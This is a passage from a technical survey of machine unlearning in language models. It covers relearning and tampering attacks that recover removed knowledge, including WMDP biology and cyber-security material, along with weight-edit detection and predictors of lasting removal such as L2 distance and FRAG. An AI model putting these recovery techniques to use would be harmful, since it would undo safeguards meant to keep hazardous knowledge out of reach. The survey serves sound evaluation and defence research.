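Concentrating an update in a few layers or directions may help it survive rounding, but it also makes the update easier to find. Anyone who has the original weights can compute ΔW, and the two vectors in a single ROME edit reveal what it changes and for which subjects. An attacker with those weights wouldn't need this analysis to get the old answer, since the original model still gives it. Detection matters more to a person who has only the edited model, or who suspects that someone else planted a false fact.

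A concentrated update can be detectable even without the original weights. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random weights with a typical size of 0.02 has a largest singular value of about 2.6. Adding a rank-one update with an L2 norm of 10 creates a singular value of about 10, which would be easy to spot. A random update with the same norm, spread over every direction, would raise the largest singular value by less than 1%, too little to notice. Trained matrices have strong directions of their own, so real edits are harder to find than in this example.

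Youssef and colleagues, in their work on tracing and reversing edits, treat detection as a defence against malicious edits. A user who receives a tampered model could look for the inserted fact in the weights and undo the change. The same technique could also undo an edit made to protect privacy.

LUNAR, an unlearning method that Ranjan and colleagues use for comparison, may have the same weakness. It redirects the model's activations on forget-set questions so that the model generates an "I don't know" response. In its basic form, it retrains only one MLP output matrix. In an informal experiment on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the resulting update was close to rank one, and cancelling its main direction restored all the forgotten answers. Without the original weights, the experimenter still identified the edited layer by comparing activations on refused and answered questions, and recovered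 about 45% of the answers.

These LUNAR figures come from a single small project and deserve less weight than the published results. The unlearned material was a set of invented legal contracts, which may be easier to recover than knowledge a model has learned from many documents. Spreading the redirection over several layers might make it harder to find, but the project tested only the single-layer version.

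## Recovering removed behaviour by further training

Someone who can fine-tune an unlearned model may be able to recover the removed behaviour without finding a flaw in the model's rounding or searching its hidden layers. A relearning test imitates this attack, but its results are easy to misread because training can teach a model new things as well as uncover what it already stores.

### Telling recovery from new learning

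Suppose a model has unlearned the birth years of 100 people. If an experimenter trains it on all 100 and it then answers correctly, the training may have taught it the years again. Some researchers therefore count how many training steps the model needs, because it should recover hidden knowledge faster than it learns new knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this count has no reliable baseline. If the model recovers the years after 50 steps, it is unclear whether 50 is few or many.

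To test whether an unlearned model still stores the removed facts, an experimenter can split the forget set into a training part, T, and a test part, V, then train the model on T only and test it on V. The facts must be independent, so that nobody could work out a fact in V from those in T. Strangers' birth years meet this condition, so a model that gives the right years for V after training on T must still have stored them. Training on T can recover V because unlearning often suppresses the whole forget set in a similar way, and undoing the suppression for some facts then undoes it for others.

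Deeb and Roger base the test on a definition of removal. Let $Y$ be an answer that could easily have been different, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If $\theta$ is the model's weights after the original training and $U$ is the unlearning procedure, the procedure has removed the fact only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, the unlearned weights must contain no clue about which answer was in the training data. High accuracy on V shows that they do contain one. Low accuracy shows only that this particular attack didn't find it.

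Some correct answers on V will be guesses, and training on T may improve the model's guessing by familiarising it with the question format. The best control is a retrained reference model that receives the same training on T. If the unlearned model then scores clearly higher on V than the reference, some of the knowledge survived unlearning.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

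Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three covered facts the model had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from the MMLU benchmark, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The fourth covered random birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, trained on four and tested on the fifth.

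They unlearned the facts with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, and mainly considered models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained knowledge. Pretraining Llama 3 again without the facts was out of the question, so they used the original model as the comparison:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on } V \text{ after training on } T}{\text{original model's accuracy on } V \text{ after training on } T}$$

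The recovery rate was at least 88% for facts from pretraining. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. Even when RMU was applied to the dates so strongly that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, relearning recovered much of what the model had lost.

The recovery rate is not adjusted for guessing, and a model that knows nothing would get about 25% of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 65%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would correspond to a score of 57%, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would have survived by either measure.

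Unlearning looked more effective on the birth years. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, not far above guessing. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a Llama 3 model that had never seen the birth years and trained it on T. It scored at most 31.2% on V. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so that unlearning can easily reverse the change. Facts about TOFU's invented authors are also taught through fine-tuning, so a method that resists recovery on TOFU may fail to do so on knowledge from pretraining.

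This contrast rests on one set of fine-tuned facts, and an earlier version of the experiment gave a different result. In that version, a few names accidentally appeared twice with different birth years, and relearning did recover the information. Deeb and Roger corrected the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicates.

Deeb and Roger also ran the test on a model they knew still held the facts. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten years fell to 35%, and relearning quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts even when they come from fine-tuning, which makes its failure on the other fine-tuned models somewhat more informative. But they warn that the test could miss facts if unlearning hid each one in a different part of the network.

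### Recovery from loosely related data

An attacker may not have any of the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested how closely the training data must be related to the target. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten TOFU authors, then retrained it on forget-set questions that omitted one chosen book by each author. After light unlearning, the retrained model named the omitted book more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning and relearning for more than 40 steps both made recovery harder.

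For WMDP, they trained unlearned models on paragraphs of general information based on public articles, such as basic facts about influenza. They checked that no paragraph contained an answer to a test question. A language model then graded the models' answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table gives the average grades for Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, after unlearning with LoRA.

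| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The original model scored 5.92, so relearning restored most of the lost score. But the grades may overstate how much dangerous knowledge returned, because they reflect how relevant and useful an answer seems. In the example that Hu and colleagues print, the unlearned model's answer is a jumble of word fragments, so part of the improvement could come from the model writing coherent sentences again. Checking the answers for specific correct facts would help separate recovered knowledge from recovered fluency.

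An artificial experiment gives cleaner evidence. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared together, then unlearned the male names until the model never produced the pair. They retrained it on the lists only up to "Anthony", so it never saw "Mark" again. After 17 steps of retraining, the model produced the pair in every test if the original data had repeated it seven times, in 23% of tests if three times, and in none if once. Retraining on other text worked less well, with success rates of 20% for female names and 9% for gibberish.

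Relearning data therefore seems to work best when the original training linked it strongly to the target. A failed attack with unrelated text is weak evidence of removal, because other text might have restored the behaviour. The result also depends on the form of the final test. Hu and colleagues found that relearning easily restored an RMU model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences about the same material.

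### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared relearning with other attacks on a larger scale. They used eight methods to unlearn the biology part of WMDP from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave them 65 models at different stages of unlearning. Five of their eleven attacks searched for prompts that bring out the knowledge. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its activations, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it.

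The table covers four of the methods and gives the accuracy of the best model from each on the biology questions. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, pushes activations on forget-set text away from their original directions. TAR trains a model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. The last column gives a quality score for longer answers, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
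|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Most of these methods would have looked successful if tested only with prompt attacks. Fine-tuning undid them within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. All 65 models were derived from one that could already answer questions on the material, so there was no comparison with a model that had never learned it, but one training step is very unlikely to have taught so many answers from scratch.

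TAR resisted the attack best, but its models were poor at producing fluent text. Its low score after the attack may therefore reflect general damage more than successful removal, a risk in any comparison between models of unequal utility.

Relearning tests may also be useful for models whose weights stay private. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did so on 60 of them against prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which had kept the attacks secret from the researchers who built the defences. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what users might extract through prompts, although these results cover only one base model.

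### How the attack's settings change the verdict

The same unlearned model can appear robust or fragile depending on how it is attacked. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) mainly propose a score for predicting relearning from the weights, but they also varied the attack on models that had forgotten 20 of TOFU's 200 authors. The table gives extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs less of an answer to complete the rest. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

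| Further training | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| Retain set, 1 epoch | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| Forget set, 1 epoch | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 |
| Both sets, 1 epoch | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| Both sets, 10 epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 |

After training on either the forget set or the retain set alone, RMU appears to have removed what the model knew about the authors more thoroughly than NPO. One epoch on both sets reverses the ranking. It isn't clear why combining the sets is so effective. An epoch on both covers 4,000 questions, compared with 400 for the forget set alone, so the amount of training could explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because an epoch on the 3,600 questions of the retain set recovered almost nothing. Training for ten epochs on the forget set alone would be a useful comparison.

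These attacks train the model on the same answers that are used in the test, so the retrained reference model is needed to show how much of a score could come from new learning. Its score rose from 0.060 to 0.365 over ten epochs, even though it had not been trained on the forgotten authors before the attack. A good part of RMU's score of 0.999 could therefore be new learning. After one epoch the reference model's score had barely changed, so RMU's score of 0.461 at that point is much clearer evidence that some of the removed knowledge remained.

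The learning rate also had a large effect. After one epoch on both sets, RMU's score was 0.047 at a learning rate of 0.000005, 0.611 at 0.00002 and 0.134 at 0.0001, a rate that damaged all the models. At this highest rate, the score also depended on the training algorithm. It was 0.035 with plain gradient descent in small batches (SGD) and 0.597 with Adagrad, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

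Chen and colleagues treat a setting as uninformative if none of the models recovers in it. This is sensible, because the attack may be too weak to recover anything. A stricter rule would require each attack to succeed on a model known to contain the hidden knowledge, like the one Deeb and Roger built by training half the layers at a time.

### Models that never learned the material

For knowledge from pretraining, the closest substitute for a retrained reference is a model whose developers filtered the topic out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on all the data and others without documents that seemed relevant to biological threats. The stricter of the two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

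The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topic. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the topic. This didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which must therefore have left the knowledge in place.

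Rathi and Radford (2026) found a smaller advantage for filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model trained with whole medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as an RMU model. Hiding individual medical tokens in all documents raised this to 13 times as many. Document filters miss medical passages in otherwise unrelated documents, so the document-filtered models had probably learned some medicine. The RMU model began with worse predictions than the filtered models but improved almost immediately, as we would expect if it still stored the knowledge.

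However, slow relearning does not prove that a model lacks knowledge of a topic, because training can make a topic harder to learn than if the model had never encountered it. *DETER* reports that actively suppressing a topic during pretraining, in addition to filtering it out, more than doubled the fine-tuning needed to learn it, compared with filtering alone.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, similarly found that BERT-Tiny, a small model, took an average of 252 steps to relearn a task after unlearning, while a version that had never learned the task took 75 to learn it. They then rescaled the query and key matrices in one of the unlearned models, which changes neither its predictions nor the information it contains, and its relearning time fell from 280 steps to 25.

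This works because rescaling changes how fast different weights learn. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$ has the same effect as dividing the query learning rate by $\alpha^2$ and multiplying the key learning rate by $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 8$, the queries learn 64 times more slowly and the keys 64 times faster.

Rosati and colleagues applied this rescaling to O'Brien's models and fine-tuned them on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps.

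| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled with $\alpha = 8$ | 69.3% | 54.0% |

They conclude that the filtered models' resistance is an artefact of how the weights are scaled. The evidence doesn't fully support this. Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions but only about 60% of the gap on the held-out ones, which better test knowledge that the attack didn't supply. The table also compares a rescaled filtered model with an unfiltered one at its original scale, and rescaling might have made the unfiltered model learn faster too. In addition, the attack was much shorter than O'Brien's 10,000 steps. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on relearning speed alone, and to test whether a model's resistance survives rescaling.

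## Whether distance in weight space predicts lasting removal

Relearning tests are slow, and their results depend on the attack's settings. A number computed from the weight update alone would be a much faster test if it predicted the attacks' results. The simplest candidate is the L2 distance between the weights of the original and unlearned models, on the idea that a small change is easy to reverse.

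### Image classifiers that recovered from retain data alone

The main evidence that distance in weight space predicts lasting removal comes from Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They studied small image classifiers, not language models. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, trained to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. Networks of this size take little compute to train, so the researchers could compare every method with a retrained reference model.

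The forget set in the main experiment was 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes, which a network tends to misclassify unless it has trained on them. The retrained reference model classified typical aeroplanes correctly almost every time, so a high score on those after an attack would not have been evidence of what the unlearned model still stored.

After unlearning, many models classified about 50% of the forget set correctly, close to the reference model's score. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone. For several methods, accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100%, while the reference model stayed at about 50%. The fine-tuning data included none of the forgotten pictures, so the unlearned weights must still have held information about them. Fine-tuning on new pictures of the same classes restored somewhat less accuracy, which suggests that the original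 training pictures were particularly effective at recovering that information.

Forgotten knowledge recovered most after methods such as circuit breaking and training on random labels, which had moved the weights only a short distance. Two methods that were more resistant to recovery had moved the weights further. Both fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights, one by penalising their squared sizes and the other their absolute sizes. The comparison covers about a dozen methods, which differ in much more than distance. For instance, the two shrinking methods never train on the forget set.

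Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for loss barriers on the straight line between the original model and each of the others. They found a high barrier on the line to the retrained reference model, and barriers on the lines to the models produced by the two shrinking methods. They found none for SCRUB, a vulnerable method that trains the model to make different predictions from the original on the forget set.

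### Pushing the weights away on purpose

To test whether greater separation would cause greater resistance, Siddiqui and colleagues designed three methods that create it:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retain set with an extra term that rewards distance from the original weights.
- CBFT (connectivity-based fine-tuning) raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and current models, which creates a barrier.

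Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg produced the largest L2 distances and resisted relearning better than earlier methods. CBFT created the largest barrier of any method but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted relearning less than the other two. The researchers therefore consider distance a more reliable predictor of resistance than barrier size.

However, CBFT did resist relearning on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable when the researchers applied it with the same settings to a network about twice as large, and they suspect those settings were no longer suitable. The methods that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on test images.

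Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found something similar in language models. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. In one experiment, they trained it to copy the outputs of a reference model that had seen only English, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The bilingual model's weights must have kept something useful for Korean that its outputs didn't reveal.

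Their method, UNDO, starts with an unlearned model, damages all its weights, and then trains the damaged model to copy the undamaged one. If $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise, the damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

When $\beta$ is zero, every weight shrinks by the fraction $\alpha$, so the relative L2 distance between $\theta$ and $\theta'$ is exactly $\alpha$. Models with a larger $\alpha$ resisted relearning better but needed more training to repair, while the amount of noise usually mattered less. In the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a retrained reference model did, with 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining. On Gemma-2-2B, it made the model more resistant to relearning on WMDP but lowered its general-knowledge score by an average of 4.88%. The researchers attribute this drop to having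 too little data for the repair.

These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the distance themselves. But Weight Distortion and UNDO both damage the whole network, then rebuild only the behaviour they want to keep. The damage may prevent recovery by destroying stored information, with distance as a by-product. If so, moving the weights equally far without destroying anything wouldn't help. (Greater distance also went with greater resistance in the detoxification experiments by Sepahvand and colleagues.)

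### Moving far and removing nothing

*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Someone who has an image classifier from before and after unlearning can compare the two to work out which pictures it was meant to forget. WARP makes this harder by moving the weights further from the original while keeping the predictions nearly the same. The paper tests the method against privacy attacks, not relearning, but it shows that a developer can easily add distance unrelated to removal.

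Distance of this kind can make relearning either slower or faster. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the key and query weights in two models without removing any information. In the model trained on unfiltered data, they multiplied the key weights by 24 and divided the query weights by 24, which moved the key matrices by 23 times their norm. The median number of updates needed to reach 60% accuracy on the attack's training questions rose from 125 to 225. In the model trained on filtered data, they multiplied the query weights by eight and divided the key weights by eight, which moved the query matrices by seven times their norm. The median fell from 150 updates to 125.

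To increase distance in weight space more crudely, Chen and colleagues added random noise to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They compared the result with their own unlearning method, forget-retain pruning. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's cyber-security questions before and after one epoch of training on retain data.

| Model | L2 distance | Before attack | After attack | General knowledge (MMLU) |
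|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| Random noise | 404 | 56.2% | 53.5% | 74.0% |
| Forget-retain pruning | 443 | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

The noise removed very little, so the attack had almost nothing to restore and the noisy model's accuracy didn't rise. Because the model had also moved almost as far in weight space as the pruned one, it could be mistaken for a robustly unlearned model.

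This rules out using distance as a score on its own. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that, among models that have unlearned equally well, those that moved further are harder to reverse. Checking the accuracy before the attack would have excluded the noisy model from that comparison. Unlike this control, Weight Distortion also repairs the network after adding noise.

### The forget-retain alignment gap

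Chen and colleagues argue that resistance depends on which weights an update changes. Their score, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), is higher when the changed weights matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It takes about 25 seconds to compute for a model with a billion weights, against about 30 minutes for their shortest relearning attack. For one weight matrix, the calculation has four steps:

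1. Run the original model on samples of the forget and retain sets. For each input $j$ of the matrix, record the typical size of its activation on forget data, $x_j^f$, and on retain data, $x_j^r$.
2. Score how important each weight $W_{ij}$ is to the two sets:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

3. Square each entry of the weight update to get $D_{ij} = (\Delta W_{ij})^2$.
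4. Measure how closely the pattern of changes matches each pattern of importance, using cosine similarity, and subtract:

$$A_f = \frac{\sum_{ij} F_{ij} D_{ij}}{\|F\|\,\|D\|}, \qquad A_r = \frac{\sum_{ij} R_{ij} D_{ij}}{\|R\|\,\|D\|}, \qquad \text{FRAG} = A_f - A_r$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For a whole model, the sums and norms cover all the attention and MLP matrices together.

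Suppose that a matrix has two inputs. The first has an activation of 4 on forget data and 1 on retain data, and the second has 1 and 4. The matrix and its importance scores, ignoring $\epsilon$, are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0.25 \\ 8 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 4 \\ 0.5 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both $F$ and $R$ have a norm of about 8.96. The table compares three possible updates.

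| Update | L2 distance | $A_f$ | $A_r$ | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the 2 to zero | 2 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Add 1 to every weight | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Set the −2 to zero | 2 | 0.06 | 0.89 | −0.84 |

All three updates have the same L2 distance. Only the first mainly changes a weight that matters for the forget set, and it has by far the highest score. Subtracting $A_r$ is essential because an update that changes every weight also changes the ones that matter for the forget set. In the noise experiment, $A_f$ alone was 0.38 for the noisy model and 0.22 for the pruned one, so it would have wrongly ranked the noisy model higher. The full FRAG scores were 0.004 and 0.092, respectively.

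FRAG has the opposite weakness to L2 distance, because cosine similarity ignores the size of the update. Reducing the 2 to 1.999 would also score 0.84, although the model would behave almost exactly as before. A high FRAG score therefore isn't evidence that an update has removed anything.

### Why the changed weights might stay changed

The case for FRAG rests on how fine-tuning moves weights. Each output of a matrix is a weighted sum of its inputs, $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$, so the gradient of the loss $L$ for a single weight is

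$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x_j$$

A training example gives no gradient to weights whose input is zero. Suppose a retain-set example has inputs of 0 and 3, and the gradient for the first output is 0.5. The gradients for the two weights in the first row are then 0 and 1.5. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the second weight by 0.015 and leaves the first unchanged. An edit to the first weight would survive any amount of training on such examples, but the same training could undo an edit to the second because it keeps adjusting that weight.

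Real activations are rarely exactly zero, and the attacks by Chen and colleagues mostly used AdamW, a training algorithm that rescales each weight's step. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simplified AdamW moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient. If the first input were 0.001 instead of 0, the first weight's gradient would be 3,000 times smaller than the second's, but both weights would move equally far. The full algorithm averages gradients over many steps, so small gradients would partly cancel if they kept changing sign, but not if their sign stayed the same.

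Training can also restore an answer without moving the edited weight back. Chen and colleagues note that their argument is approximate and weakens if the attacker has forget data, because that data activates inputs that retain data leaves inactive.

FRAG should therefore work best when the attacker trains on retain data alone, but the results don't consistently show this. Selective pruning, one of the methods tested, deletes whole neurons that are more active on forget data. For a 3-billion-weight Llama model that had forgotten 20 TOFU authors, selective pruning's FRAG score was nearly 200 times RMU's. Yet training on retain data raised extraction strength by 0.123 after selective pruning and by only 0.024 after RMU. RMU's weakness appeared when the attacker trained on both retain and forget data.

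### How well the two scores predict relearning

Forget-retain pruning applies the principle behind FRAG directly. Within each row of an MLP matrix, it ranks the weights by their size and their importance to the forget and retain sets. It then sets about 3% of them to zero, preferring large weights that matter for the forget set and not for the retain set. When Chen and colleagues instead selected weights by size alone, or by size multiplied by either forget-set activation or the ratio of forget-set to retain-set activation, the model's utility fell to zero.

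To compare FRAG with L2 distance, they used 30 unlearned TOFU models, covering five methods, three sizes of forget set and two sizes of Llama 3.2. They trained each model for one epoch on both the forget and retain sets and measured how much extraction strength rose. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and this rise. A perfect predictor of resistance would have a correlation of −1.

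| Models | L2 distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| The 24 without forget-retain pruning | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The second row matters because it leaves out the pruned models. FRAG and the pruning method use the same importance scores, so FRAG is almost certain to favour those models. On these figures, FRAG remains a good predictor without them, and L2 distance is almost useless. In the larger Llama model, greater distance even went with slightly more recovery (+0.13).

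However, the published correlation for FRAG doesn't match the scores and results listed for each model in the paper's appendix. Recomputing the correlations for the 24 models gives the published −0.10 for L2 distance, but only about −0.30 for FRAG instead of −0.74. Rounding in the listed scores can't explain the gap, since even the most favourable way of breaking ties gives −0.38. The published correlations may come from a different version of the score, since a table of alternatives describes FRAG's importance term as weight size times forget-set activation, without dividing by retain-set activation.

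Both scores mainly separate pruned models from the rest. The 12 pruned models moved an L2 distance of 111 to 192, while the other 18, which were unlearned with GradDiff, NPO or RMU, moved less than 3.1. FRAG ranged from about 0.002 to 0.06 for the pruned models and was below 0.0002 for the others. Among those 18, the listed FRAG scores have almost no correlation with recovery (+0.09). The correlation for L2 distance is +0.38, meaning that models that moved further tended to recover more, the opposite of what the score should predict, although a sample this small could produce that correlation by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG distinguishes these methods only coarsely. Most published unlearning methods are of the same kind as these three, so neither score would give a developer much help in choosing between them.

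A comparison between the two pruning methods gives better evidence that the choice of weights matters. In the 1-billion-weight model, deleting 5% of the MLP weights by selective pruning moved the model a distance of 120 in weight space and left its utility at 0.50. The attack then raised extraction strength by 0.144. Deleting 1.5% by forget-retain pruning moved the model only 89 and left its utility at 0.48, and the attack raised extraction strength by 0.079. Although forget-retain pruning moved the model less, it caused more forgetting before the attack and allowed about half as much recovery, at nearly the same utility.

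### The retrained reference model moved a short way

The retrained reference model is the hardest case for L2 distance. The table shows results for the 1-billion-weight model after unlearning 20 authors, with extraction strength before and after one epoch of training on both sets.

| Model | L2 distance | Utility | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 3.3 | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
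| RMU | 1.3 | 0.577 | 0.056 | 0.701 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.402 | 0.096 | 0.396 |
| Selective pruning | 120.1 | 0.499 | 0.131 | 0.275 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 111.3 | 0.408 | 0.062 | 0.121 |

The reference model resisted the attack best and kept the most utility, although forget-retain pruning moved the weights 34 times as far. Lasting removal evidently doesn't require a large distance. The models without pruning fit the distance hypothesis a little better, because the reference moved further than RMU and NPO. But RMU moved slightly further than NPO and recovered much more.

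The reference model is so close to the original because both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained Llama model, and the fine-tuning data of both includes 180 of the 200 authors. A reference model for knowledge learned in pretraining would need a separate pretraining run and could end up much further away, so there is probably no single distance that counts as far enough.

Chen and colleagues don't report a FRAG score for the reference model. That score would be a valuable test, because the reference model defines lasting removal and should therefore score high on any measure of it. But it may well score close to zero, because the difference between two fine-tuned models is probably spread over most of the weights, and FRAG gives such updates very low scores. If so, FRAG would measure only one way of making removal last.

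Forget-retain pruning also falls short of the reference in ways that don't show after one epoch. After ten epochs on both sets, its extraction strength was 0.752, compared with 0.365 for the reference, which had never been trained on the authors. Pruning had therefore probably left much of the information about them in the model.

Lost utility doesn't fully explain the advantage of forget-retain pruning over other methods. When Chen and colleagues ran RMU at different strengths and compared models of similar utility, extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much after RMU as after forget-retain pruning. But stronger pruning always lowered utility further. As the share of deleted MLP weights rose from 0.5% to 10%, extraction strength after training on retain data fell from 0.219 to 0.064, while utility before that training fell from 0.544 to 0.143. Distance and FRAG both rose with pruning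 strength, so either could have predicted lasting removal, but so could the damage to the model.

### Barriers in language models

Loss barriers, the other predictor from the image experiments, seem to predict little in language models. Chen and colleagues measured the barrier between the original and unlearned weights for 42 TOFU models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or forget-retain pruning. The barrier was zero for all 42, though they differed greatly in how much they recovered. Only selective pruning produced barriers.

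Cheng and Amiri instead examined the line from each unlearned model to the retrained reference. On TOFU, measures of forgetting changed smoothly along this line only for NPO. They take this as a sign that most methods reach similar behaviour by a different mechanism from retraining. NPO was also more resistant than RMU and GradDiff in the tests by Chen and colleagues, which fits this interpretation, but one method isn't enough to establish a pattern.

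In a separate experiment on WMDP's cyber-security questions, Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of several models along a curved path between two NPO models. The averaged model resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text much better than an ordinary NPO model. An average can't be further from the original than the furthest model included in it, so extra distance probably doesn't explain this. Cheng and Amiri suggest that averaging moves the model to a flatter region, where small weight changes have less effect on the loss.

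### Other predictors

The choice of optimiser can also affect how well unlearning withstands later fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues kept the unlearning objectives the same but replaced AdamW with an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on a tenth of the TOFU forget set. Extraction strength ended lower with the new optimiser than with AdamW for GradDiff, NPO and RMU. With RMU, the new optimiser also changed hidden activations more than AdamW did on forget data, and about as much on retain data. The distance between activations may therefore predict lasting removal better than the distance between weights, although the researchers didn't test this across many models.

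Some results seem to contradict the idea that larger changes last longer. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that a score for structural change related to the forget set correlated positively with recovery (+0.65) across 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. This is probably because the outcome measured was recovery, and a model that has unlearned nothing has nothing to recover, so it scores low on both measures. Two of the most changed models had been unlearned with RMU and a variant of it, and relearning raised their accuracy by 27 and 30 percentage points. Models with large changes on general text recovered little because unlearning had badly damaged them.

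Chen and colleagues also use the rise in extraction strength as their outcome, so the same problem could affect their correlations. When a method leaves much of the knowledge in place, there is less to recover. Comparing the final level of recovery among models that had forgotten equally well and kept the same utility would avoid this problem.

Two other measures have had some success in predicting recovery in language models. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that a geometric quantity called the cliff gap correlates with recovery at three sizes of Llama 3. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scores how accessible the forgotten knowledge is before any attack. Higher accessibility correlated with more recovery (+0.35) and, more strongly, with fewer training steps needed to recover (−0.70).

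Training models to do well on such a score can make unlearning easier to reverse. When *Measure, Don't Optimize* added a penalty that lowered accessibility during unlearning, the models recovered more of the forgotten knowledge after the attack.

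## Which directions of internal activity an update changes

Weight changes affect a model's answers only through its activations, so some researchers measure changes in activations rather than in weights. Rescaling a model's query and key matrices without changing what it computes alters distances between weights, but not distances between hidden activations. Researchers can also compare how far activations move on forget-set inputs and on retain-set inputs. The drawback is that the result depends on the chosen inputs.

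### Principal components

A hidden activation in an 8-billion-weight Llama model is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it can vary along 4,096 independent directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how much a set of activations varies along them.

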